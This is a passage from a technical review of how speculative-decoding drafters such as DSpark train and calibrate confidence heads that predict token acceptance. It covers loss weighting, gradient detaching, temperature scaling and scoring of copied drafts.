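- The cross-entropy loss, with weight 0.1, raises the drafter's probability for the token that comes next in the training text.
- The L1 distance between p and q, with weight 0.9, is 2 minus twice the overlap, so reducing it directly raises the chance of acceptance.
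- The confidence loss, with weight 1.0, is the binary cross-entropy between the head's score and the overlap. It has no extra weight on rejections.

These weights are a poor guide to how strongly each loss affects training. In the three-token example from the earlier sections, if the head predicted the overlap perfectly, the weighted losses would be 0.12, 0.36 and 0.50. The confidence loss would be the largest, but its gradient with respect to the logit would be zero, because the 0.50 is entropy that no head can remove.

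Each loss also has a weight of exp(−(k − 1)/γ), where k is the token's position in the block and γ is the block length. With seven drafted tokens, this weight falls from 1 at the first position to 0.42 at the last. Early positions get more weight because a rejection there discards every drafted token after it.

Position weights multiply both terms of the cross-entropy by the same factor, so they don't bias the scores as rejection weights do. The best score at each position is still the mean label. Position weights matter when the head is too simple to fit every position well, because they make it fit the early positions more closely than the later ones.

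γ can also be set separately from the block length. NVIDIA's *dllm loss*, a page of code documentation, lists default values of 7, 5 and 4 for blocks of 16, 10 and 8 positions, each including the anchor. In the shortest of these blocks, which has seven drafted tokens, the last token's weight is only 0.22.

#### Training text

Cheng and colleagues took 1.3 million samples from an open instruction dataset, discarded the existing answers and had each target model write its own. Mathematics and code make up 78% of the data, and chat makes up 18%. They trained each drafter on this data for 10 epochs. *Kimi-K3 DSpark*, an openly released drafter, was trained on only about 150,000 samples because its developers had limited computing power.

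NVIDIA's *Train a DSpark Drafter for Speculative Decoding*, a guide to the company's open implementation, explains why the target model should write the answers in the training data. During training, the drafter continues from the tokens in that data, not from its own earlier guesses, so text from another source would train it on contexts that differ from those it gets in use. The same concern applies to models that can write out their reasoning before answering. Cheng and colleagues generated their offline training and test data with reasoning mode off, while NVIDIA's guide describes a setting that matches the training format to reasoning mode.

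Unlike SpecDec++, DSpark therefore never mixes drafted tokens into the training text. The target model wrote every earlier token in a training block. This roughly suits a head that predicts acceptance given that all earlier tokens were accepted, but the match isn't exact, because accepted tokens occur in proportion to min(p, q) rather than p. In the three-token example, c makes up 30% of the target model's own text but only 12.5% of accepted drafts (0.1 out of 0.8). Training thus overrepresents positions that follow tokens the drafter underrated. Nobody seems to have measured whether this affects the scores.

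#### Labels that keep moving

SpecDec++ can compute all its labels before training, because neither model changes and each label needs only two probabilities. In DSpark, the drafter changes at every training step and the overlap changes with it, so DSpark has to recompute the labels each time, using the target model's full distribution.

To avoid sending that distribution between machines, Cheng and colleagues rebuild it locally from the target model's last internal state. To limit how much text the drafter has to process, they also pick a fixed number of random anchors in each response, cut out a block at each one, and pack blocks from different responses into dense batches. The drafter's workload then depends on the number of blocks, not on the length of the responses.

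In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, p also changed during training. The developers first trained DSpark with the large model frozen. They then continued training it during post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from bulk text. The large model was changing during this stage, and they wanted to keep the drafter aligned with it so that the drafter could also speed up the text generation that post-training requires. Gradients from DSpark's losses did not reach the large model.

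### What information reaches the head

A confidence head can only distinguish cases that differ in its inputs, and designs vary widely in how much of the draft those inputs include.

| Design | Token being scored | Earlier drafted tokens | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDec++ | Yes | All | Linear, or residual with adjustable depth |
| Acceptance-guided decoding | Yes | All on the same branch | One residual layer |
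| DSpark | No | Only the previous one | Linear |
| ForeSpark, before drafting | No | None | One hidden layer |

In DSpark, the backbone computes all its internal states before the serial stage chooses any tokens. If two possible drafts share their fourth token but differ in the first three, they get the same score at the fifth position. The target model's distribution at that position depends on all four tokens, so it could differ a great deal between the two drafts. But each DSpark score is ready before the serial stage draws the token it refers to, whereas a SpecDec++ score is ready only after another drafter pass.

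Sun, Zhu and colleagues apply much of the SpecDec++ recipe to a drafter that proposes trees, in *Acceptance-Guided Adaptive Speculative Decoding for Efficient Large Language Model Inference*. The drafter combines its previous internal state with the embedding of a drafted token, and the head scores the token from the resulting state. Two alternatives at the same position can therefore get different scores, which isn't possible with DSpark's head. The labels are again acceptance ratios, and the loss is a weighted cross-entropy. The training text is half target-model tokens and half drafted ones, compared with 15% and 85% in SpecDec++. The larger share of target-model tokens should make the context more coherent, but it leaves fewer drafted tokens to learn from. They trained the head once, on the ShareGPT dataset, and used it on four kinds of task.

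At the other extreme, *ForeSpark* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts acceptance before the drafter has proposed anything. Its estimator receives the anchor token's embedding and a vector that combines the target model's internal states at that token. It compresses both into 256 numbers, passes them through one nonlinear layer, and outputs a conditional acceptance logit for each position at each possible draft length, or 120 logits for drafts of up to 15 tokens.

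Each draft length has its own predictions because positions in the drafter exchange information in both directions, so requesting a shorter block can change the tokens at its start. Depending on the length, between 4% and 38% of shorter drafts differed in at least one token from the start of the 15-token draft. Even so, a single set of 15 predictions was just as accurate with this drafter. After the drafter has produced its tokens, a different estimator scores them again, using the tokens as input. An estimate made before drafting cannot use them, so it is best understood as a forecast of how predictable the coming text is.

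### Does a larger head help?

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the effect of head depth. As mentioned earlier, divergence fell from 0.412 with a linear head to 0.383 with the deepest one. About three-quarters of that drop came from the first residual layer.

Deeper heads produced small and uneven gains in speed. With w_rej = 6, going from a linear head to D = 4 raised throughput by 1.1% on Alpaca, 2.6% on grade-school mathematics and 3.6% on coding problems. With equal weights, however, the D = 4 head was slower than the D = 2 head on Alpaca and mathematics. Each comparison used 150 prompts, so the ranking of the deeper heads may well be noise.

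Making the head deeper adds little computation. The SpecDec++ head's overhead was too small to distinguish from timing noise of about 0.0006 seconds per drafter pass. A linear head on this drafter has about 4,000 weights. Even a full layer of the same width would have about 17 million, or a quarter of a percent of the drafter's 7 billion. Cheng and colleagues report that DSpark's serial drafting stage added 0.2% to 1.3% to the time per round at a batch size of 128, but they don't give a separate time for the head.

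There is much less evidence about the confidence head's inputs. Cheng and colleagues varied the drafter's depth and block length. They also tried a serial stage that carries a running summary of all earlier tokens in the block, which improved accepted length only slightly over the Markov head. Those experiments measured draft quality, not the confidence scores. No published ablation seems to compare DSpark's confidence head with and without the previous token's embedding, or to test adding the candidate token as an input.

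Sun and colleagues tested removing the head. On a 7-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding, the speedup was 2.78 with the head and 2.76 without it on a dialogue benchmark, and 2.66 with it and 2.59 without it on Alpaca. The gains on the other two tasks were 0.01 and 0.03. The Alpaca gain of 0.07 is the largest, but the four runs behind it had a standard deviation of about 0.25 (a variance of 0.065), so the gain is too small to show whether the head helped there.

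### Settings in the open implementations

Several open toolkits can now train a DSpark confidence head. According to its documentation, vLLM's Speculators turns the head on by default, gives its loss a weight of 1.0, and includes the previous token's 256-number embedding as an input. Users can turn off either the head or that input. If they disable the Markov head, they must also drop the embedding, so the confidence head receives only the backbone's internal state. AngelSpec's documentation lists similar options, along with a different backbone and an optional correction to the drafter's internal state that has no effect at the start of training and develops from there.

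The released head reads the drafter's internal state unchanged, while NVIDIA's version for DeepSeek V4.1 first rescales the state to a standard size. This matters for a linear head because the size of the input affects the confidence score. Doubling every number in the input would double the logit and raise a score of 0.8 to 0.94.

NVIDIA warns that the released confidence weights give different predictions when loaded into its implementation, and that a drafter trained with rescaling needs the same rescaling when deployed. The company has not yet validated this change's stability in full-scale training. In its example configuration, the confidence loss trains the drafter's backbone as well as the head, but an optional setting for V4.1 turns this off.

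## Why is the label kept out of the gradient?

DSpark trains its confidence head to predict the overlap while the drafter is still learning, and the drafter's distribution q helps determine that overlap. The confidence loss can therefore fall in two ways. The head's score can move closer to the overlap label, as intended, or the drafter can shift the label to a value where the loss is lower, even if that makes its drafts worse.

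Training software traces the loss back through every calculation that produced it and adjusts the trainable weights it finds. The label is the overlap between p and q, and q comes from the drafter. Unless the programmer prevents it, the confidence loss will therefore adjust the drafter's weights too, which changes the label. Detaching the label prevents this by making the software treat its value as a constant. The step is easy to forget in DSpark because the drafter's own loss uses the same L1 distance between p and q, and in that loss the gradient has to pass through q.

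Some designs don't have this problem. SpecDec++ adds its head to a finished drafter, so q is fixed. Gu and colleagues train the drafter and head together, but their labels are zeros and ones. A tiny change in q either leaves such a label unchanged or flips it, so the label provides no gradient for training. The overlap does provide one because it varies smoothly with q.

### What an attached label would do to the drafter

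If the head's score c stays fixed while the label y varies, the slope of the confidence loss L is

dL/dy = −log c + log(1 − c) = −logit(c),

where logit(c) is log(c/(1 − c)). The loss is linear in y, so the slope depends only on the head's score. At c = 0.9 it is −2.20. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it would raise the overlap. At c = 0.2 the slope is +1.39, and descent would lower the overlap. The push changes direction at c = 0.5, where the slope is zero.

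Suppose the head gives a score of 0.2 at a position where the overlap, which is the label, is 0.3. The loss there is 0.64. If the drafter got worse until the overlap reached 0, the loss would fall to 0.22, even though the drafts would be useless and the score would be 0.2 away from the label instead of 0.1.

In the three-token example from the earlier sections, q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and p = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), so the drafter gives the third token too little probability. Raising that token's raw score increases the overlap at a rate of 0.09, while raising the first or second token's raw score lowers it at a rate of 0.06 or 0.03, respectively. Suppose the gradient passed through the label. If the head's score is 0.9, the confidence loss would raise the third token's raw score, as it should. If the head's score is 0.2, the loss would lower the third token's raw score and raise the other two, moving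 the drafter further from the target model.

Even with a perfect head, letting gradients flow through the label would favor drafts whose outcome is easy to predict, including drafts that are certain to be rejected. When the head's confidence c equals the label y, the loss is the entropy of y, which is 0.69 at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.20 at either 0.95 or 0.05. The loss is zero both when every draft is accepted and when every draft is rejected.

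With some other losses, an attached label would make the head's forecast partly self-fulfilling, because training would also change the drafter to match it. Squared error, (c − y)², has slope 2(y − c) in y, so gradient descent would move the label y toward the score c. If the overlap is 0.8 and an overly cautious head gives 0.6, training would pull the overlap down toward 0.6. The binary Kullback–Leibler divergence has a similar effect because its slope in y is logit(y) − logit(c).

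### How much harm would it do in DSpark?

DSpark's other losses counteract this effect. The L1 distance equals 2(1 − y) and has a weight of 0.9, so its slope in y is always −1.8, and minimizing it raises the overlap y at every value. The confidence loss has a weight of 1.0, so its slope can be added directly to −1.8. The position weights multiply both terms equally, so they don't affect the comparison.

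| Head's score | Slope from an attached label | Slope with the L1 term added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −4.60 | −6.40 |
| 0.9 | −2.20 | −4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.80 |
| 0.2 | +1.39 | −0.41 |
| 0.14 | +1.82 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | +2.94 | +1.14 |

Without the cross-entropy term, the other two loss terms together push the overlap down only where the head's score is below about 0.14. This threshold is calculated from DSpark's default weights, not measured in an experiment. It also applies to *Kimi-K3 DSpark*, whose developers used the same three weights. It doesn't carry over to every drafter trained with open tools, because vLLM's *Loss Functions*, a documentation page for the Speculators toolkit, lists forward Kullback–Leibler divergence as the default drafting loss, and that loss doesn't have a constant slope in y.

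The cross-entropy term narrows the harmful range further, at least in simple cases. Suppose the target model is certain of the next token. The overlap y then equals the drafter's probability for that token, and the cross-entropy term adds −0.1/y to the slope. If the head's score equals the overlap, the three slopes always sum to a negative number, so training would still improve the drafts at every position. The sum comes closest to zero at an overlap of about 0.09, where it is −0.60.

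The push could still harm the drafter where the head is badly wrong. If the overlap is 0.3 and the score is 0.01, the same sum is +2.46, so the drafter would get worse at a position where 30% of its drafts were being accepted.

The unwanted push would be weak at the start of training, even though almost every draft fails then, so cross-entropy would dominate. A drafter with random weights spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, each gets about 0.00001, and changing one token's raw score barely changes the overlap. Samarin and colleagues describe the same weakness when total variation is used as a training loss for new drafters.

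An attached label would also shift the drafter's training toward tokens that the target model already accepts and away from doubtful ones. At a score of 0.9, the pull toward a higher overlap would be more than twice what the L1 term gives alone, while at 0.2 it would be less than a quarter. This might not reduce speed, since long accepted runs depend on near-certain tokens, but the shift would be unintended and would vary with the head's errors.

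Nobody appears to have published an ablation that compares an attached label with a detached one. A useful test would train the same drafter both ways and compare the overlap on new text, especially at positions with low scores. Comparing only the confidence losses would be misleading, because an attached label can lower that loss without improving the forecasts. The calculation suggests that the average difference in overlap could be small, but detaching would still be justified because it has no drawback and the drafter already has a loss that raises the overlap directly.

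### Detaching the head's input is a separate choice

The confidence loss can also reach the drafter through the head's inputs, which the drafter uses to choose its tokens. Even with a detached label, the loss can change these inputs to make acceptance easier for the head to predict.

Detaching the label keeps the confidence loss from directly training the drafter to change how often its drafts are accepted. If only the inputs are detached, the loss can't reshape the drafter's internal state to make the head's predictions easier, but its gradient can still reach the drafter through the label.

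| Label | Head's inputs | What the confidence loss can train |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | Attached | The head, the drafter's internal state, and the overlap itself |
| Detached | Attached | The head and the drafter's internal state |
| Attached | Detached | The head and the overlap itself |
| Detached | Detached | The head only |

As the head improves, the gradient that reaches its inputs shrinks toward zero, because it is proportional to c − y, the difference between the score and the label. The gradient through an attached label is proportional to −logit(c), which is still −2.20 at a correct score of 0.9. Training the internal state jointly is therefore a milder intervention than leaving the label attached.

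Leaving the inputs attached makes sense because DSpark's head is a single weighted sum and can use only information that such a sum can extract. The internal state might contain everything needed to judge a draft, but in a form that takes more computation to read. Joint training lets the drafter's deeper layers do that computation and put the result in a form the head can use. A deeper head could do more of the computation itself and would presumably gain less from joint training.

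The drawback is that the same internal state is used both to draft tokens and to predict whether they will be accepted, so a change that helps the head may also alter the drafted tokens. Detaching the label keeps the loss from rewarding such side effects but doesn't prevent them.

Gu and colleagues expect the drafter to benefit from the shared state, arguing that predicting survival encourages it to represent the features that determine agreement with the target model. Their main experiments don't use the head during decoding, so there it can help only through the gradient it passes to the drafter in training. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, their full method raised the average speedup from 4.07 to 4.39 for Eagle3 and from 4.54 to 4.81 for DFlash. Those gains can't be credited to the head alone, because the method also changes the drafting loss and gives full weight to every position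 up to the first rejection.

A related design provides contrary evidence. In *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach*, Galron, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues (2026) studied multi-token-prediction modules, small drafting layers that developers can train together with the large model. Such a module feeds its output back into itself to draft further ahead, so the loss on a later token also changes the representations used for earlier ones. They randomly blocked gradients through the internal states and token embeddings without changing the forward calculation. Of the methods they compared in joint training, this gave the highest acceptance at early draft positions, while mixing internal states from different drafting steps did better at later ones. These experiments didn't include a confidence head, so they show only that more shared gradient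 isn't always better for a drafter.

### What other drafter losses hold constant

A loss meant to improve the drafter needs the gradient through the overlap, which a confidence loss should avoid, so the overlap should not always be detached. *GrowMTP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both treatments in one system. It trains a drafting head while a language model undergoes reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate large amounts of text. Verifying that text produces the drafting head's training data.

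The loss rewards a high product of overlaps between the draft and target distributions along the block, and its gradient passes through the draft distribution q. The method treats the recorded tokens, the target model's distributions and the position of the first rejection as constants. It also detaches the target model's internal states before the drafting head reads them, so the drafting loss can't interfere with the reinforcement learning. A head trained from random weights on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an accepted length of 2.91 after 500 steps, counting the target model's own token, and text generation ran 2.13 times as fast.

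In *DBLAST*, Karimi, Gao and Hassanpour (2026) hold a selection rule constant instead. They train a drafter on text from the target model and compare the two models' probabilities for each prefix of a block. The loss covers successively longer prefixes, up to and including the first one for which the drafter's probability is less than a tenth of the target model's. This cutoff depends on the drafter's own probabilities, but gradients pass only through the selected terms, not through the selection. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification makes the loss a biased estimate of expected accepted length.

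In D-PACE, a training method for drafters, the weight on each position's loss depends on the drafter's own confidence. NVIDIA's documentation describes these weights as detached. If gradients flowed through them, the drafter could reduce its loss by lowering the weights on difficult tokens instead of learning to predict them.

### What do the released implementations do?

Cheng and colleagues give the formulas for DSpark's label and its three losses, but they don't say whether the label or the head's inputs are detached. The formulas give the same values with or without a detach, so finding out what DeepSeek did requires reading DeepSpec, the released code for training these drafters.

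| Implementation | Is the label detached? | Are the head's inputs detached? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpec | Unconfirmed; the paper is silent | Unconfirmed; the paper is silent |
| vLLM's Speculators | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel | Implied for DeepSeek V4.1, but not stated | Optional for DeepSeek V4.1, off by default |
| AngelSpec | Undocumented | Undocumented |

These entries are based on papers and documentation, not source code, so software marked "undocumented" may still detach the label. The Speculators documentation covers the head's inputs and loss weight, and the AngelSpec documentation includes the overlap formula, but neither covers how gradients flow.

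The best clue is NVIDIA's setting for DeepSeek V4.1, which detaches the head's inputs "so its loss cannot back-propagate into the draft backbone". That is true only if the label is detached too, since an attached label would give the loss another path to the backbone. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on one line of documentation and applies to one version of the software.

Anyone training a head can check that the label is detached by computing the confidence loss alone, with the head's inputs detached. The gradient on every drafter weight should then be zero. If any gradient is nonzero, the label is still attached.

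### Learning a label that keeps moving

A detached label still changes as the drafter learns, so the head must keep adjusting. If the drafter is improving, a head fitted mostly to earlier labels will tend to give scores that are slightly too low. The head's inputs also change with the drafter's internal state, so the same head weights can produce different scores a few hundred steps later. A falling learning rate reduces both problems toward the end of training. *Kimi-K3 DSpark*, for example, trained for 6,891 steps on a cosine schedule, which makes the final updates very small.

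The moving label also makes it hard to judge progress from the confidence loss. Even for a head that always predicts the overlap exactly, the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.69 as the overlap rises from 0.05 to 0.5, then falls to 0.50 if the overlap reaches 0.8. Subtracting the label's entropy, as Huang and colleagues did, removes this effect.

He and colleagues face an additional delay because they are also training the large model. The drafting head trains on distributions recorded from the latest round of text, but the large model is updated again before the next round. They derived a bound on the mismatch and found that it stayed small in their runs.

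A simple remedy would be to freeze the drafter at the end of training and train only the head for a little longer. The label for each training position would then stop changing, and the extra training should take little compute because a linear head has so few weights. The published DSpark recipe doesn't include this step.

However, lag probably doesn't explain the main error in DSpark's scores. A head that lags behind an improving drafter should underestimate acceptance, but Cheng and colleagues found the raw scores were too high. One possible cause is that the labels come from the drafter's own training text. The drafter goes through that text ten times, so its overlap with the target model may be higher there than on users' requests.

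## Are the scores calibrated, and how are they corrected?

The raw scores from DSpark's confidence head rank drafted tokens well but are too high. Cheng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.81 to 0.90 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3% to 8% in offline tests. Sequential Temperature Scaling, a correction applied after training, reduced the average ECE to about 1%.

The evidence behind these figures is fairly narrow. That part of the paper uses the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, and its reliability diagram covers only the Alpaca dataset. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the ranges cover positions in the block, datasets or both. The diagram's caption refers to prefix survival, so the errors are probably for the multiplied scores rather than the scores at single positions. DeepSeek's production heads get the same correction, but the paper gives no calibration figures for them.

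### Why the loss doesn't guarantee calibration

Binary cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the mean label, so a flexible head with plenty of data should be calibrated on its training text. DSpark's head is only a weighted sum, so its scores can be right on average but all be wrong. Suppose one feature of the drafter's internal state takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, with mean overlaps of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The best fit from a weight and a constant gives scores of 0.54, 0.82 and 0.94. Their average is correct, but the lowest and highest scores are each 0.04 too high and the middle one is 0.08 too low, and more training data wouldn't change this.

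The text a head scores in use also differs from the text it was trained on. DSpark's head trains on blocks written by the target model but is then applied to tokens the drafter has just sampled. The target model would never write some of these tokens, so the training data has no examples of what follows them, but the scores at those later positions still go into the survival estimate. SpecDec++ does train on drafted tokens, but in the incoherent mixture described earlier, which Huang and colleagues suspected of causing overconfidence. It also gives rejections extra weight, which pushes the scores toward underconfidence.

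Subject matter and sampling temperature can shift too. DSpark's training data is mostly mathematics and code, while Alpaca is chat, so the change of domain may cause some of the overconfidence in the diagram. The labels describe acceptance only at temperature 1.

The score at a given position is meant to be the probability of acceptance once the target model has accepted every earlier token in the block, but the training blocks include positions that a real draft would seldom reach. This mismatch should, if anything, make the scores too low. Suppose half of all text is easy, with an acceptance probability of 0.9 at every position, half is hard, with a probability of 0.5, and the head's inputs don't distinguish them. The mean label is 0.7 at every position, so a perfectly trained head gives each of the first two tokens a score of 0.7 and estimates that both survive with probability 0.49. The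 true probability is 0.53, because the blocks that get past the first position are mostly easy ones.

*TreeSpark* shows that this choice of data matters. The test used only tokens whose predecessors the target model had all accepted. The ECE was 0.059 when the correction was fitted to every drafted token, and 0.0105 when it was fitted only to tokens of the same kind as those in the test. The effect may be smaller for DSpark's head, whose training text contains no rejected tokens. DSpark's raw scores are too high, so other causes must outweigh this one, but no published experiment separates them.

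### How small errors grow

If the true acceptance probability is 0.85 at each of seven positions, the whole block is accepted with probability 0.32. If the head predicts 0.90 at each position, the estimate is 0.48. The expected number of drafted tokens kept is 3.85, but the head's scores imply 4.70, so a scheduler using them would overestimate by nearly one token per round.

The errors compound like this only when they are in the same direction. Scores of 0.90 and 0.80 multiply to 0.72, almost exactly the true product, 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225.

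A much smaller bias would be enough to explain the measured ECE. If the head gave 0.87 at each position instead of the true 0.85, it would estimate the seventh token's survival probability as 0.377 instead of 0.321. That gap of 5.7 percentage points is within the range that Cheng and colleagues reported.

### Temperature scaling, one position at a time

Ordinary temperature scaling divides the head's logit z by a constant T, so the score becomes σ(z/T). Unlike sampling temperature, T changes only the confidence score, not the drafted tokens. A T above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves scores away from it. At T = 1.5, 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.6 becomes 0.57. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data.

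Temperature scaling often reduces miscalibration but doesn't eliminate it. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) tested it on small models that find names in text. Their scores ranked correct answers well, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, but were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24 to 0.47. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.45 to 0.28 on one news dataset.

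Sequential Temperature Scaling fits a separate temperature for each position and judges it by the survival estimate, which is what DSpark's scheduler uses. Cheng and colleagues fit the temperatures on a held-out validation set, from left to right:

1. At the first position, they try a grid of temperatures and keep the one that gives the lowest ECE.
2. At the second position, they try the grid again, with the first temperature fixed. For each candidate, they multiply the two scaled scores and compare the product with how often both tokens survive.
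3. They continue to the end of the block, always leaving the earlier temperatures as they are.

Suppose the validation set has two equally common kinds of block. The head gives raw scores of 0.95 and 0.90 to the two positions of a confident block, and 0.80 and 0.70 to those of a doubtful one. The first token actually survives in 90% of confident blocks and 74% of doubtful ones, and both tokens survive in 75% and 47%. If each kind of block has its own bin, the search looks like this:

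| Position | Temperature tried | Confident blocks: estimated survival | Doubtful blocks: estimated survival | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.021 |
| 1 | **1.3** | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.029 |
| 2 | **1.4** | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.014 |

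The search gives 1.3 for the first position and 1.4 for the second. Without correction, the estimates for both tokens surviving would be 0.855 and 0.56, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098.

Fitting the product has two practical advantages over fitting each position's score separately. A later temperature can correct some of the error left by an earlier one. Every validation block can also be used at every position, because a block that fails early counts as a failure at all later positions. With separate fitting, the seventh position can use only blocks whose first six tokens were accepted, which is 38% of blocks if each position has a true conditional acceptance probability of 0.85.

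However, a temperature can't move a score across 0.5. If the head gives 0.4 where the true probability is 0.3, a T above 1 raises the score toward 0.5. A T below 1 lowers it, but also raises any scores above 0.5 at the same position. *TreeSpark* uses a two-parameter map that can also shift all the scores up or down.

#### What happens to the ranking

All blocks share the same temperature at a given position, so the correction doesn't change the order of their scores there or the AUC of those scores, which is why Cheng and colleagues describe it as order-preserving. It can still change the order of the survival estimates, which are products of the scores across positions. Suppose one draft has raw scores of 0.99 and 0.77, and another has 0.875 at both positions. Their raw survival estimates are 0.762 and 0.766, so the second draft ranks slightly higher. With the temperatures from the earlier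 example, the estimates become 0.683 and 0.654, and the first draft ranks higher.

This matters because the scheduler compares survival estimates across requests. The new order may well be better, since the temperatures were chosen to make the products more accurate, but the AUC of the raw products doesn't necessarily apply to the corrected ones.

### What a low ECE can hide

ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are. Suppose a head gives 0.51 to tokens that the target model accepts 60% of the time, and 0.49 to an equal number that it accepts 40% of the time. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.09. With fifteen, both groups are in the middle bin, where the average score and the average acceptance rate are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero. A grid search that minimizes ECE can therefore select a temperature more because of the bins than because of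 the scores. Log loss would avoid this because it doesn't use bins.

ECE also measures absolute gaps. If deep positions survive 4% of the time and the head's estimate is 6%, the ECE is only 0.02, even though the estimate is 50% too high.

Averaging over workloads can hide larger errors within each one. If a score of 0.8 means a 70% chance of acceptance in chat and 90% in code, and the validation set contains both equally, the pooled ECE at that score is zero. Sequential Temperature Scaling would leave the score unchanged, and the scheduler would verify too many chat tokens and too few code tokens. Fitting a temperature for each domain would help, but the server would need to know each request's domain. Per-domain temperatures still wouldn't correct errors that vary between requests in the same domain.

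The same model can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which is about a model that chooses between options, reports average confidence 22 percentage points above accuracy for one type of question and 12 points below it for another.

Huang and colleagues trained the SpecDec++ heads only on Alpaca but also tested them on coding problems and grade-school mathematics, which gives some evidence about changes of domain. The fastest combination of head and stopping threshold differed between datasets. With a rejection weight of 6, the three shallowest heads ran fastest at a threshold of 0.7 on Alpaca and mathematics but 0.9 on code. The higher threshold let drafting continue at a higher estimated risk of rejection, so the heads may have overestimated that risk on code. However, the thresholds tested were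 0.2 apart, and the best threshold can differ between tasks even when the scores are accurate.

These errors reduced speed only slightly. One head with a single threshold of 0.7 reached more than 99.3% of the best speed on all three datasets. A stopping rule is less sensitive to such errors than a scheduler that adds up expected tokens.

### Trimming hides the outcomes

A server could use live traffic to check calibration only on the tokens that the target model verifies, since each verification pass shows which of them it accepts. When the scheduler uses the scores to shorten drafts, it cuts the tokens with the lowest estimated survival before the target model checks them. If the head's scores are too low for some kind of text, the server therefore loses the results that would reveal the error.

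Suppose the scheduler cuts 100 blocks after their third token, and the target model accepts all three tokens in 60 of them. The fourth token couldn't have survived in the other 40, because an earlier token was rejected, but its outcome in the 60 is unknown. Using only the blocks with known outcomes would give a survival rate of zero at the fourth position, while the true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

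LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang*, a blog post about adding DSpark to the open-source serving engine SGLang, describes two ways to recover the missing outcomes. The engine has three verification modes:

| Mode | Tokens the target model checks | Tokens the engine can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The whole block | Any accepted prefix |
| Compact | Only those the scheduler selects | Accepted tokens within the selection |
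| Cap-accept | The whole block | Accepted tokens within the selection |

Cap-accept produces the same output as compact mode but also shows which tokens the target model would have accepted without trimming. It loses the time savings from trimming, so it is better suited to a separate measurement run than to everyday service. In a mixed test with blocks of six tokens, the scheduler selected an average of 5.24 tokens for grade-school mathematics, 3.78 for chat and 2.91 for poetry. The engine kept 88% to 97% of the tokens it could have kept with full verification. This is good evidence that trimming lost few acceptable tokens, but a scheduler can get the same result with badly calibrated scores if the scores are in the right order.

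The other method is an estimator that works during ordinary compact runs. After the engine trims the end of a draft, the target model still generates the text for that stretch. The estimator uses those later tokens and their log probabilities to estimate a range for how many of the trimmed tokens the target model would have accepted. It assumes that drafts start from tokens with similar properties whether or not the engine trims. This assumption could fail if trimming makes drafts start more often in difficult places.

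LMSYS also added ECE to the engine's per-request metrics but published no values, and describes its current calibration fit as a first approximation.

Verifying a small random share of blocks in full would take less compute. Liu and colleagues do something similar for drafts copied from earlier text. In every sixteenth round that has such candidates, they use one verification slot for a token the scheduler had left out, chosen from the group with the fewest recorded outcomes.

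### Scoring drafts that come without probabilities

When a user asks for a small change to a program, much of the answer repeats the input, so a drafter can search for an earlier occurrence of the latest tokens and propose the tokens that followed it. This takes almost no computation, but it produces no distribution q and no internal state for a confidence head to use, so copied drafts need a different kind of estimate.

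Ranjan and Venkitesh (2026), in *Hybrid Spark*, combine this method with DSpark. Their copying drafter looks for the longest earlier match of the last 5 to 15 tokens and proposes up to 15 more. A logistic regression then estimates the conditional acceptance probability at each position from details of the match:

- The position in the draft has its own constant. On general text, acceptance rises from 0.76 for the first copied token to 0.96 for the fifteenth, because the target model usually continues copying once it has started.
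- The length of the match counts, with a bonus if it reaches the limit of 15 tokens.
- For matches that reach the limit, the regression also uses how much further back the two passages agree, up to 256 tokens.
- A yes-or-no feature records whether the second-best match predicts the same next token. When the two matches disagree, the target model accepts the first copied token only 24% of the time, compared with 81% otherwise.

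The published coefficients for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target give these estimates for the first copied token:

| Match length | Does the second-best match agree? | Length of the repeated passage | Estimated acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 5 | 0.45 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | Yes | 15 | 0.79 |
| 15 | Yes | 30 | 0.94 |
| 15 | Yes | 256 | 0.999 |

The labels come from replaying text that the target model had already written with greedy decoding. At each point, the software reruns the search and compares the proposed tokens with what the model wrote next. This gives exact labels without running the target model again, and no scheduler has removed any outcomes. Ranjan and Venkitesh fitted the regression on 764 general prompts and held out another 766. For Qwen3, the fitting half supplied about 135,000 copied tokens, of which 89% matched.

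The ECE was 0.012 on the held-out prompts and 0.032 on EditBench, a code-editing benchmark not used in the fitting. Without the length of the repeated passage as an input, the ECE on EditBench rose to 0.132. The regression was fitted on general text, where long copies are less common, so without that feature it could not detect them in code.

The better calibration improved speed only modestly, because most of the benefit came from having any reasonable estimate. In a test of the copying drafter alone, with 128 simultaneous requests, adding the length of the repeated passage to the regression raised throughput on another code-editing benchmark by 1.8%. A constant estimate of 0.893 for every token reached 97% of the full regression's throughput, while verifying every copied token took nearly twice as long.

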